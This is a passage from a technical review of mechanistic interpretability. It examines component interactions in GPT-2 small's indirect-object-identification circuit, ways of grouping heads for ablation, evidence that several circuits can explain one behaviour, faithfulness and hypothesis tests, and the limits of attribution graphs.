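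The 128 group masks are among the 67 million, so grouping adds no error to the individual measurements. It can also turn a high-order interaction into a single effect. If a researcher ablates the three interchangeable components as one group, the drop of 2.5 appears in the first test. But every group-level number is a total, which can be small even when its terms are large.

### What a group-level interaction contains

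For two groups G and H with no members in common, the interaction is I(G,H) = Δ(G and H) − Δ(G) − Δ(H). Since the effect of ablating a set is the sum of its members' single effects and interactions, subtracting Δ(G) and Δ(H) removes every term that lies wholly inside one group. This leaves

I(G,H) = Σ I(T), summed over all sets T with at least one member in each group.

For two groups of components G and H, there are (2^|G| − 1) × (2^|H| − 1) sets that contain at least one component from each group. For the four S-inhibition heads and the four induction heads, that is 225 sets, of which only 16 are pairs.

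Vaidvanathan and colleagues published the pairwise terms between the S-inhibition heads and four other classes, so readers can see what a total would hide. The sums in the last column leave out the terms for triples and larger sets, which a real group ablation would include.

| Class paired with the four S-inhibition heads | Pairs | Range of I | Sum of I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 12 | −0.012 to −0.167 | −0.77 |
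| Induction | 16 | −0.018 to −0.503 | −2.16 |
| Previous token | 8 | −0.004 to −0.252 | −0.56 |
| Negative name mover | 8 | +0.112 to +0.630 | +2.62 |

All 36 pairs in the first three rows are negative, so a researcher could merge the three classes and still get the right sign. Adding the two negative name movers to the same group would move the pairwise total from −3.49 to −0.87, even though the absolute values of the 44 terms add up to 6.10.

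The same cancellation occurs across the whole circuit. The effects of ablating each of its 26 heads alone add up to 5.66, but ablating all 26 together lowers the logit difference by 4.75, so the 67 million interactions among them sum to −0.91.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also treated the circuit and the other 118 heads as two groups. The interaction between the groups is −2.52, which is why ablating all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by only 3.68. Ablating the 118 heads lowers it by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated, so without the circuit these heads must push the model towards the wrong name. Four masks were enough to find this, but they cannot show which of the 118 heads are responsible, or whether the heads that help when the circuit is intact are the same ones that do harm when it is ablated.

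### When a class has unlike members

The eight backup name movers behave very differently from one another. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured how each one interacts with the three name movers as a group. The values add up to +1.06, but two heads account for about four fifths of that. A researcher who saw only the total might wrongly conclude that the backups generally compensate for lost name movers.

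One of the two, L10H2, is an ordinary backup, since its ablation effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are missing. The other, L11H2, works against the right answer in the intact model (−0.36) and helps only when the name movers are missing (+0.24). Of the four backups that most resemble name movers, three have interactions with them of at most 0.02 in size. The class therefore contains heads that compensate, heads whose effect changes sign, and heads that do neither.

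### Ways to form the groups

**Layers.** Grouping heads by layer requires no knowledge of what they do, and GPT-2 small's 12 layers have 4,096 masks, which would take about two hours to test. But this method assumes that heads in the same layer belong together. In layer 10, the IOI circuit has a name mover, four backups and the stronger negative name mover, L10H7. Their single effects partly cancel, adding up to −0.42, although L10H7's alone is −1.25. The name movers and their backups are also spread over layers 9 to 11, so ablating one layer leaves substitutes in the others. Testing all 4,096 masks would reveal this redundancy, but testing each layer alone could miss it.

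Grouping heads by function assumes that each head has one main job and that heads with the same label do that job in the same way. Vaidvanathan and colleagues warn that other models and tasks may not divide into roles as clearly as the IOI circuit does. If a function is spread over many heads, the interaction between two groups mixes several relationships and is hard to interpret.

Broad groups can also combine components that interact in opposite ways. In the enumeration of ten IOI heads by Aghilar and colleagues, the induction head L5H5 and the previous-token head L4H11 had a synergy score of 0.282 and no redundancy, while L5H5 and the duplicate-token head L3H0 had a redundancy score of 0.226 and no synergy. Ablating all three as one group of "heads that detect repetition" would reveal neither relationship.

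**Activity.** *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) grouped heads that tend to focus on the same inputs. For each of 2,000 inputs, Xu recorded every head's largest attention weight and marked it as above or below that head's median. A statistical model then estimated which heads tend to be above their medians together, and a clustering algorithm divided them into groups. In each of five tests on three models, Xu ablated one group and compared the damage with that from ablating five random sets of the same size.

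In OLMo 1B, a model with about one billion parameters, ablating ten heads from the first two layers cut accuracy on natural text from 27.8% to 10.4%, while ablating random sets of heads slightly improved the loss. The method failed in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. Ablating a group of 22 heads lowered the loss by 0.65 on the kind of inputs that had revealed the group and by 1.25 on other inputs, so heads can be active together without doing anything useful together.

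The successful tests are weaker evidence than they look. Xu reports a difference of 36 standard deviations for the ten OLMo heads, but that standard deviation comes from only five random sets. If the ten heads were no different from a random set, they would still do the most damage of the six sets one time in six. The protocol also draws the random sets from the whole model, while the ten heads are in the first two layers, where ablations may do more damage regardless of grouping. OLMo's accuracy on a synthetic test was only 1% before any ablation, so there was little correct behaviour for ablation to disrupt. None of the tests compares the damage from ablating a group with the sum of the damage from ablating each component alone, so they do not measure interactions within the groups.

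*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that respond to similar input tokens and have similar effects on the model's answer. For each neuron that matters for a prompt, it uses gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to the neuron and how much the neuron contributes to each likely answer. Requiring both similarities is meant to separate neurons that depend on the same words but have opposite effects.

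They tested the method on questions about state capitals, dividing the neurons into 16 groups. With k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, 14.4% of pairs within a group had opposite effects on every answer, compared with 0.1% for their own method. Separating helpful from harmful components would have prevented the cancellation caused by merging the negative name movers with the repetition-detecting heads. It might not have separated L10H2 from L10H10 and L10H1, two backups that do not respond to losing the name movers, because all three help in the intact model. The method also drops neurons with low attribution scores before grouping, so a backup that contributes almost nothing in the intact model never enters a group. The groups are not sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when groups are compact and distinct, was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19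 with 64.

**Learned features.** Researchers often draw attribution graphs, which show how learned features contribute to one another and to an output, and combine related features into "supernodes". *ADAG* automates this grouping for neurons. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, to group features. The model starts with the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches and then refines the groups. It is instructed to separate features that represent a concept, features that promote the corresponding word and features that suppress that word. It is also instructed to leave weak features ungrouped, which makes the graph easier to read. But redundant features can look weak individually, so this rule may discard the features that only a joint ablation would reveal.

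*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by how they respond to a set of short test prompts, using fixed rules rather than a language model's judgement. It then suppresses the features related to one entity and amplifies those related to another. The controls are stricter than Xu's, because each random set has the same number of features in each layer as the group it is compared with. A second control uses the most influential features, to check that influence alone does not explain the result. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reuses this grouping, but selects features whose role changes when a researcher edits a fact in the prompt. These interventions can show that a group as a whole has the expected effect, but not that its members interact with the rest of the model in the same way.

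### Testing a block and dividing it

A researcher can ablate a large block of components and divide it only if the ablation has an effect, rather than fixing the groups in advance. *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (2020), which applies this idea to software failures, gives the usual bound: about D × log₂ N tests are enough to find all D faulty items among N. Finding five important heads among 1,024 would take about 50 tests. According to the paper, testing items one by one is better when D is at least N/log N. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads, this threshold is about 20, so testing in blocks would not help a search for all 26 IOI heads.

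The bound assumes that a block tests positive whenever it contains a faulty item. Ablation can violate this assumption because the effects of helpful and harmful components in the same block can cancel, and a component may have a substitute outside the block. Suppose only components A and B matter, they are in different halves of the model, and the researcher ignores any block with an effect below 0.5. The halves score 0.2 and 0.3, so the search stops without finding the pair's joint effect of 2.5. If A and B are in the same half, that half scores 2.5, but once a later split separates them, both new blocks score below 0.5.

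Kramár and colleagues tried two methods that group transformer components into blocks. One patches fixed blocks and searches first inside those with the largest effects, and the other nests small blocks inside larger ones. Larger blocks take longer to search, but smaller ones leave more blocks to test. Both methods assume that a block's effect is roughly the sum of its members' effects, and neither did as well as plain attribution patching.

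A researcher can test the assumption of additivity at every split without running extra masks, because the search already measures the effects of the block and its two parts. The block's effect minus the effects of the parts is the interaction between them. Dividing GPT-2 small's 144 heads until each stands alone takes 143 splits and 288 masks, or about eight minutes. The 143 interactions and the 144 single-head effects add up to the effect of ablating every head. If the interaction at a split is large, the researcher should not discard either part just because its own effect is small. An interaction near zero is less informative, since positive and negative terms may have cancelled.

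Repeating the search with different random blocks makes it less likely that a redundant pair is separated every time. If each of five rounds splits 144 heads into two halves, a given pair has only about a 3% chance of being separated in all five. But ablating half the heads in a model usually destroys the behaviour, whether or not the pair matters. Blocks of 12 heads do less damage, but the pair then has about a 67% chance of being separated in all five rounds.

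### Why good groups presuppose the interactions

A researcher would group components whose interactions with every other component have the same sign to avoid cancellation, and put substitutes in the same group to avoid missing redundancy. Both rules require already knowing the interactions that grouping was supposed to make practical to measure.

The IOI classes also depend on this knowledge. Wang and colleagues found the backups only by ablating the name movers together, and they chose the eight backups using a cut-off they call arbitrary. Measuring the classes takes only 128 masks, but that count leaves out the work of finding them. Automated methods also rely on human choices. Xu chose the number of clusters by comparing the clusters with labels from earlier work, and Arora and colleagues set the number by hand. Vaidvanathan and colleagues leave open whether the search for functionally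 similar components can be automated.

Researchers can partly escape this circularity by proposing groups with a method that needs little compute and then testing them. If the groups are small, researchers can test every subset within each one. For the seven IOI classes, this takes 312 masks. Testing every combination of whole classes as well brings the total to at most 440 masks, or about 12 minutes. These masks would show how members of the same class interact, but not whether half of one class interacts differently with half of another. Splitting each class in two and testing all combinations of the 14 parts would take 16,384 masks, or nearly eight hours, and would still miss differences within the parts.

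A limited search found no paper from 2025 or 2026 that measures interactions between groups of components and then repeats the measurement with the same components grouped differently. Aghilar and colleagues' data would allow this without new model runs, because all 115,975 ways to divide their ten heads into groups use only masks they have already measured.

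## Do causal interventions single out one circuit?

Causal interventions often leave several circuits that explain the same behaviour equally well. The usual method for finding circuits averages each edge's score over all the prompts for a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this method returns one circuit however many mechanisms the model uses. Researchers who looked for several circuits have found them, both in networks with a handful of neurons and in GPT-2 small.

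### Two copies of the input and an OR gate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives an input X, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Two internal components, here called L and R, each copy X. The network outputs 1 if L or R is 1, so its output always equals X.

The four candidate circuits are neither component, L alone, R alone, and both. The usual test of circuit faithfulness sets everything outside the circuit to 0 and compares the circuit's output with the network's. If we keep only L, R is 0 and the output is L, which equals X. Keeping only R, or keeping both, also gives X. The empty circuit fails because it always outputs 0, which is wrong whenever X is 1. The other three all score perfectly, and testing more inputs will not separate them.

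Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates the circuit with both components but leaves L and R tied. Exchanging L and R leaves the network unchanged, so no preference that treats the two components alike can break the tie. A researcher could still pick one by an arbitrary rule, such as taking the component with the lower index, but the choice would not reflect anything about the network.

More interventions do help. Suppose the researcher sets L or R to a chosen value in both the network and the circuit, then compares the outputs. Changing a component outside a circuit doesn't affect that circuit's output, because the component is already fixed at 0. The table gives the probability that each circuit's output is wrong.

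| Circuit | No intervention | L set to 0 | L set to 1 | R set to 0 | R set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | p | p | 1 | p | 1 |
| L alone | 0 | p | 0 | 0 | 1 − p |
| R alone | 0 | 0 | 1 − p | p | 0 |
| L and R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting L to 1 makes the network output 1 on every input. The circuit with only R still outputs X, so it is wrong whenever X is 0. Setting L to 1 is an interchange intervention, which gives a component the value it would have on another input, as activation patching does. Ablations also distinguish the candidate circuits here. With L set to 0, the network still outputs X because R still works, but the circuit with only L outputs 0.

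Only the circuit with both L and R passes every test, so the added interventions give a unique answer. They show that the network uses both components, and in this example that circuit is the whole network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also proves that adding interventions can never enlarge the set of circuits that match the network exactly. This guarantee requires at least one candidate to match exactly, which a sparse circuit in a language model rarely does. If every candidate has errors, a new intervention can change which one scores best without narrowing the choice. In the example, it was also clear in advance which interventions would separate the two pathways. Finding such interventions is an open problem in a large network, where a backup may act only in some contexts.

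### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to list the possible explanations. Their main example computes the XOR of two input bits and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They treat an explanation as a place in the network where the computation happens and the algorithm it carries out. Researchers can look for either part first, so they tested both approaches.

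They first looked for where the computation happens by running each of the network's subnetworks with everything else removed. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each of these circuits as a diagram of logic gates, assigning every neuron a gate such as AND or OR whose 0s and 1s matched separate ranges of the neuron's activity. Not counting swaps of the labels 0 and 1, each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings on average, for a total of about 45,500 across the 85 circuits.

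In the algorithm-first approach, they took two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could be mapped to each one's intermediate values. XOR can be computed in many ways, such as by checking that at least one bit is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second". They tested each mapping by its interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often the algorithm and the network still give the same output after an intermediate value in both is replaced with its value on another input. They found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

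The 85 circuits may represent fewer than 85 mechanisms, because two circuits that differ by one superfluous connection count separately, and a circuit only has to give the right answer, not reproduce the network's exact output. Even so, Méloux and colleagues report that keeping only the sparsest explanations left more than one. The result for the two algorithms also does not depend on the method of counting circuits, since two different accounts of the computation both passed the causal test.

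A repeat of the experiment used hidden layers of two to five neurons and left out networks for which no valid explanation was found. The median number of circuit readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that omitted more than 30% of the components. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

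Training a network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. With three neurons per hidden layer, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and did not change significantly after that. We would expect this if several tasks have to share the same few neurons. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the number of circuits but increased the total number of readings, so it did not solve the problem either.

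Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. It had 784 inputs and two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons and an output. They could not feasibly list every circuit in the whole network, so they searched only the last layers and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, it can be joined to each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209. But the part they searched had only ten neurons, and telling 0 from 1 is an easy task. The experiment shows that the problem persists with real images, but it is weaker evidence about large networks.

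### Circuits with little in common in GPT-2 small

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for multiple circuits in two pretrained language models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The tasks were IOI, completing documentation of Python functions, and six tests of grammatical agreement, which they ran separately and pooled.

Chen and colleagues give each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges an on-off switch. They use gradient descent to search for a small set of edges that performs the task with every other edge set to zero, and whose removal makes the model fail the task. They call such a set a sheaf, to distinguish it from circuits that work only when the remaining edges carry values from another prompt. To find a second sheaf, they run the search again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first.

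On IOI, the search found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, although two random sets of those sizes would share about 46 edges, half as many.

| Task in GPT-2 small | Accuracy of the two circuits | Overlap with the penalty | Overlap without the penalty |
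|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100% and 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% |
| Six grammar tests, pooled | 96.8% and 92.6% | 5.1% | 26.4% |
| Gender of pronouns such as "herself" | 96.0% and 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% |
| Python documentation | 98.9% and 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% |

Without the penalty, runs that differ only in their random starting point find circuits that overlap by about 20%. With the penalty, the search can avoid most of the shared edges and still find a circuit that works nearly as well, so the overlap is not good evidence for one true circuit.

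The two IOI circuits overlap much more in their components (64.2%) than in their edges, so they differ mainly in how they connect the heads and MLP layers. The component overlap is only weak evidence of a common mechanism, because each circuit includes about 70% of all the components, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 54%.

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times for each task. The IOI circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy, and together they used 7,382 different edges. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, but 20 random sets of this size would almost certainly share none. Those 11 edges alone reach over 90% accuracy, and the model without them does little better than guessing. The IOI circuits therefore seem to share a small core while differing in most of their other edges, although Chen and colleagues take the shrinking intersection as evidence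 against a common core.

Pythia-160M gave a similar pattern on weaker circuits. Its 20 IOI circuits averaged about 80% accuracy and shared 39 edges out of 11,470.

Other methods also return different circuits for reasons unrelated to the task. The procedure in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* tests edges one at a time, and Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which it visited heads within a layer. Its IOI circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in every run. Resampling the prompts adds further variation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that the choice of method can matter more than the choice of task. Two attribution methods found circuits for the same task with a Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while circuits that one of those methods found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

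### The three-edge circuit

Chen and colleagues searched the subsets of the 11 shared edges and found a circuit with only three edges, which run from the input to MLP layer 0, from that layer to head L10H7, and from that head to the output. With every other edge zeroed, this circuit chose the right name on 86.7% of IOI prompts.

This is surprising, because L10H7, a negative name mover, normally works against the right answer. It plausibly happens because the head uses separate signals to determine where it attends and what it copies, and the circuit keeps only the second. The head must then attend equally to every earlier word and lower the score of each name. In a sentence with "John" twice and "Mary" once, the score of "John" falls more, so "Mary" ends up with the higher score. If this is right, the circuit solves the task with a shortcut very different from the intact model's method.

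To see whether the full model needs these edges, Chen and colleagues removed them while leaving all the others in place.

| Edges removed from the full model | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The model can do the task without any single edge, but not without any two. Removing either of the last two edges alone lowers accuracy by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, while removing both lowers it by 68.4, an interaction of 68.1 points. An interaction this large would normally mean that each edge backs up the other, but these edges are consecutive links in a chain, so removing either one should already stop the signal. Accuracy also hides partial damage, because a prompt counts as correct until the model scores the wrong name above the right one. The logit difference might therefore show that the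 single removals do more harm than accuracy suggests, but it would not explain why removing both edges is so much worse. The result needs replication.

The 31% accuracy is also well below the 50% that guessing would give, so the damaged model is systematically biased toward the wrong name and has not simply lost the information.

The three edges look essential as a group. Removing them from the IOI circuits found earlier cut average accuracy to 52.3%, and when Chen and colleagues excluded them from the search, it found no circuit above 80%. However, IOI mixes two kinds of sentence. In one, the answer is always the first name ("Jason and Dustin found a necklace. Dustin gave it to"), and in the other it is always the second. For each kind separately, the search found accurate, sparse circuits without any of the three edges. Chen and colleagues conclude that even this core is not intrinsically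 necessary. But a circuit could succeed on one kind of sentence by favouring a position, without identifying the repeated name, so these results do not show that the model can do the full IOI task without the core.

### A counting argument for multiple circuits

Chen and colleagues also try to prove that we should expect multiple circuits. They assume that a circuit's effect on the output is roughly the sum of its edges' effects. If we divide the possible effects into a grid with spacing δ and there are more circuits than grid cells, two circuits must fall into the same cell and therefore have effects within δ of each other. Under a further condition on the numbers, some such pair must also share few edges. If the right answer leads by a wide enough margin, a difference of δ does not change the prediction.

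Assuming that effects add rules out the interactions that make circuits hard to find. That assumption is doubtful when the experiment sets about 97% of the edges to zero, because this is a large change to the model. The counting step also shows only that two circuits agree with each other. Both could be wrong about the task, so a separate condition is needed to ensure that they agree with the full model.

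The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of prompts. With 1,000-edge circuits, 1,000 prompts and two answer logits, the circuits outnumber the cells only if no edge changes a logit by more than about δ/250. For realistic tasks, then, the case for multiple circuits depends more on the experiments than on the theorem.

### Does an explanation need to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it supports accurate predictions and control. They cite a dispute about a method that searches for the part of a network's activity that represents a given variable. Makelov and others objected that changing this activity can switch on normally dormant pathways, and so misrepresent how the network works. Wu and others replied that the method still predicts and controls behaviour, which was its purpose. On this view, the two sides disagreed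 more about the goal than about the evidence.

The OR network shows the limits of this reply. The circuit with only L predicts the network's output for every input, so it is good enough for that purpose. But it implies that ablating L will stop the behaviour, which is false because R still produces it. Someone who wants to disable the behaviour needs to know about both pathways. Méloux and colleagues mention that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics also coexist, but those make the same predictions for every experiment. The choice between the L and R circuits has practical consequences because they make different predictions about ablation.

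Researchers disagree about whether the circuits found in language models are interchangeable in practice. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied the prompt statistics while keeping the task the same. The resulting circuits differed in structure but carried out the same computation, a pattern the paper calls phantom specialisation. This would fit the shared core in the IOI experiment if most of the differences are in edges that have little effect.

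*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, finding that circuits obtained by varying the analysis in defensible ways are not functionally interchangeable. Both results can be true, because changing the prompts and changing the method may produce different kinds of variation. A researcher who finds two circuits therefore has to test whether they give the same answers to the questions of interest.

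### Do stricter tests restore uniqueness?

Requiring a circuit to match more of the model's behavior may narrow down the possible circuits. Chen and colleagues report some evidence for this from Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep. When they optimized circuits only to get the task right, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When they optimized circuits to match the model's whole distribution over next tokens, the lowest overlap rose to 34.0%. On the Python task, the same change raised the lowest overlap from 10.9% to 34.4%.

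The stricter goal also made the circuits larger, from about 320 to 499 edges on IOI and from 1,749 to 3,428 on the Python task. Chen and colleagues think the method keeps more edges because it has to preserve predictions that have nothing to do with the task. If so, some of the added agreement is on behaviour unrelated to the task.

Interchange interventions are a stronger test than ablation in the OR network, but they did not single out one explanation of the XOR network, where 159 mappings passed perfectly. The results differ partly because a mapping is judged only on the neurons it uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a sufficiently flexible mapping can score highly even if the network does not implement the proposed algorithm. It cites work by Sutter and others in which such methods produced explanations of networks with random weights.

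Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter form of causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions. It would require every state of the network to correspond to something in the explanation, and a causal justification for leaving out any component. They don't test whether this leaves only one explanation. In the OR network, it would reject L alone and R alone, because leaving out either one changes how the network responds to interventions. The remaining explanation would be as large as the network.

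The same problem is likely in a language model. A circuit that matches the model under every ablation must include every backup that any ablation might activate, and checking it means testing exponentially many masks. A researcher can limit the test to the interventions that matter for a particular purpose, such as ablating any single head. That makes the circuit smaller and the test feasible, but the test can't distinguish circuits that differ only under untested interventions.

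### Would the problem disappear in larger models?

The enumeration studies used networks with a few neurons, so their results might not carry over to language models. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why. In their experiments, adding neurons produced more explanations, while adding tasks produced fewer. A large language model has far more of both, so we can't extrapolate from either trend alone.

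The direct evidence from pretrained models favours multiple mechanisms. In Yavuz's experiments, non-overlapping sets of neurons could each change an answer, although this was rarer when the model was confident. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes earlier work on Llama-2 7B in which several parallel pathways write the answer at the same time during step-by-step reasoning. It also cites a theoretical result that gradient descent on hierarchical data tends to spread predictive power over several components, so others can compensate when one is ablated.

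These findings refute the general assumption that each behaviour has one circuit, since one counterexample is enough. They don't show how common multiple mechanisms are, and checking every subset of GPT-2 small's edges is infeasible because there are roughly 10^9,780 of them. Chen and colleagues' search samples only a few, and it is flexible enough that some of its circuits may reflect the search more than the model. Running it on a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights would help test this. If it also found sparse, accurate circuits there, finding many in the trained model would be weak evidence that the trained model uses many mechanisms.

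## What do researchers report instead of interactions?

Papers on circuits seldom report interactions. Most report a score for each component or edge, and the results of one or two joint ablations that test the chosen circuit as a whole. Some compare the circuit with random ones, and a few report ablating a group of components hypothesized to do the same job. Interactions affect all of these results, but a reader usually can't tell by how much.

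### Ranked scores

Researchers usually rank components by their noising scores and keep those above a threshold, so they don't measure how one component's effect changes when another is missing.

Suppose a model has four components besides A and B, and each of the four adds 0.4 to the metric regardless of which others are ablated. Ablating all six lowers the metric by 4.1, of which 2.5 comes from A and B. The noising scores are 0.4 for each of the four, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for A, so a researcher who builds a four-component circuit from the highest scores leaves out A and B. That circuit recovers 1.6 of the 4.1, or 39%. The best circuit of the same size, B with three of the others, recovers 85%. Ranking by denoising scores picks A, B and two of the others, which recover 80%.

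Methods that learn which edges to keep, such as Edge Pruning, are better in principle than methods that test edges individually, because they test whole sets and so interactions influence which edges they keep. But they still output only a list of edges, which doesn't show which ones depend on each other.

### Faithfulness as a joint ablation

The usual test of a chosen circuit is its faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define it as the share of the metric's total change that the circuit recovers:

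f(C) = [v(C) − v(nothing kept)] / [v(N) − v(nothing kept)].

Running only the circuit C means ablating everything outside it, so the same number is

f(C) = 1 − Δ(outside C) / Δ(N).

Δ(outside C) is a joint ablation effect, so it includes every interaction among the outside components. For the IOI circuit, Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured a drop of 1.44 from ablating the 118 outside heads and 3.68 from ablating all 144, which gives f = 0.61. (Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% comes from a different ablation, which replaces outputs with their averages.) The 1.44 combines 118 single effects with about 3 × 10^35 interactions, and the total does not show how much each contributes.

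In the six-component example, adding B to the circuit of four raises f from 0.39 to 0.95, although the rise predicted from B's noising score is only 0.07. A researcher who plots f against circuit size would see the jump, but would need more ablations to learn that B is replacing A. The value of f can also be high because errors cancel. For example, a circuit that omits one component worth +1.0 and another worth −1.0 has an f of 1 if their effects add.

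Computing f takes three masks: one that leaves the model intact, one that keeps only the circuit, and one that ablates everything. Adding a fourth mask that ablates only the circuit is enough to compute the circuit's interaction with the rest of the model, which is −2.52 for the IOI heads.

### Random circuits and hypothesis tests

A faithfulness of 0.61 means little without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised five statistical tests. Three of them compare a circuit with an ideal one:

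- **Equivalence.** On random prompts, the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other about half the time, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is ablated, the remaining model's performance should have no statistical relationship with the full model's.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge of the circuit should change its score more than removing a useless edge would. To estimate the effect of useless edges, Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit and remove edges from those.

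They applied these tests to two programs compiled with Tracr and to four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers. The four include the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that has appeared before, and the docstring circuit, which predicts variable names in Python documentation.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
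| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it. Both tests assume that the circuit is ideal unless the data show otherwise, so a circuit can also pass because the test used too few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real difference.

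The other two tests compare the circuit with 100 random circuits. A circuit is sufficient if it matches the model better than at least 90% of them, and partially necessary if ablating it does more damage than ablating at least 90% of them. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits matched the model significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Ablating any of the four circuits from trained models also did more damage than ablating random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. So these circuits are far from arbitrary, though none is ideal.

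The minimality test removes one edge at a time, so it can make redundant edges look unnecessary. Shi and colleagues partly address this by removing edges cumulatively, starting with the least important. They could remove about half of the Greater-Than edges and a fifth of the IOI edges with little loss, but they tested only one order of removal. The IOI circuit's faithfulness also rose and fell as they removed edges, which they link to its negative name movers.

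Shi and colleagues also found that ablating the whole model did less damage on the IOI and Greater-Than tasks than ablating only the circuit. This happened when they ablated with values from another prompt, but not with zeros. They concluded that knockout damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit. Vaidvanathan and colleagues later found the same pattern for IOI with whole heads, and the interaction of −2.52 accounts for it.

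### Group knockouts

Knocking out a group of components chosen on the basis of a hypothesis can reveal a high-order interaction that scores for single components miss. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads this way. Vaidvanathan and colleagues write that such searches do not scale and are "no longer standard practice".

Researchers still remove single groups of components to show that they matter. Yavuz describes Goodfire's experiment on Qwen3-32B, in which removing 18 neurons lowered the probability of "Scar" to 0.24, while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91. This comparison shows that the 18 neurons matter more than most, but not whether they matter individually or only together. If researchers also removed each of the 18 neurons alone and measured all the effects in logits, they could calculate the total interaction inside the group by subtracting the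 sum of the single effects from the group's effect.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph represents a model's computation on one prompt as a network of features whose effects add. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed the current version in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They train a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network whose learned features replace the model's MLP layers. For a chosen prompt, they add the transcoder's errors back as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each head attends to each token) and the normalisation denominators at their values on that prompt. The resulting "local replacement model" exactly reproduces the original model's output on that prompt.

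With these quantities fixed, the input to a feature t is a plain sum,

h(t) = Σ a(s) × w(s,t), summed over the earlier features, input tokens and error terms s,

where a(s) is the activity of s and w(s,t) is a weight that does not depend on any other feature. Each term is one edge of the graph. Removing two sources therefore lowers h(t) by exactly the sum of their edges, and their interaction is zero. This additivity comes from the freezing, so it is no evidence that the original model combines features additively. On another prompt, the attention patterns differ and so do the weights.

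Interactions can still occur inside the replacement model because a feature becomes active only if its input exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and two sources contribute 0.9 each. With both present, the input and the feature's activity are 1.8. Removing either source or both turns the feature off, which lowers its activity by 1.8. The interaction is the effect of removing both minus the two separate effects, or 1.8 − 1.8 − 1.8 = −1.8. The feature needs both sources, even though the two edges of 0.9 look like independent contributions.

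Freezing attention also removes any effect that one feature has by changing where a head attends. The graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and they suspect the word acts mainly through attention. In the IOI task, the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers' attention. A graph built with frozen attention would leave out this dependence, which is one of the main interactions in the circuit.

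Circuit tracing can also miss backup features, which become active only after another feature fails. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the method for open-weight models. According to the software's PyPI page, *circuit-tracer*, it computes the effects of features with non-zero activity, so a backup feature would not appear in the graph of the intact model.

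Ameisen and colleagues accepted that the replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original, so they tested the graphs by intervening in the original model. When they ablated features, the changes in later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graph predicted. They also applied the same perturbation to both models. One layer later, the directions of the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the errors grew considerably over further layers.

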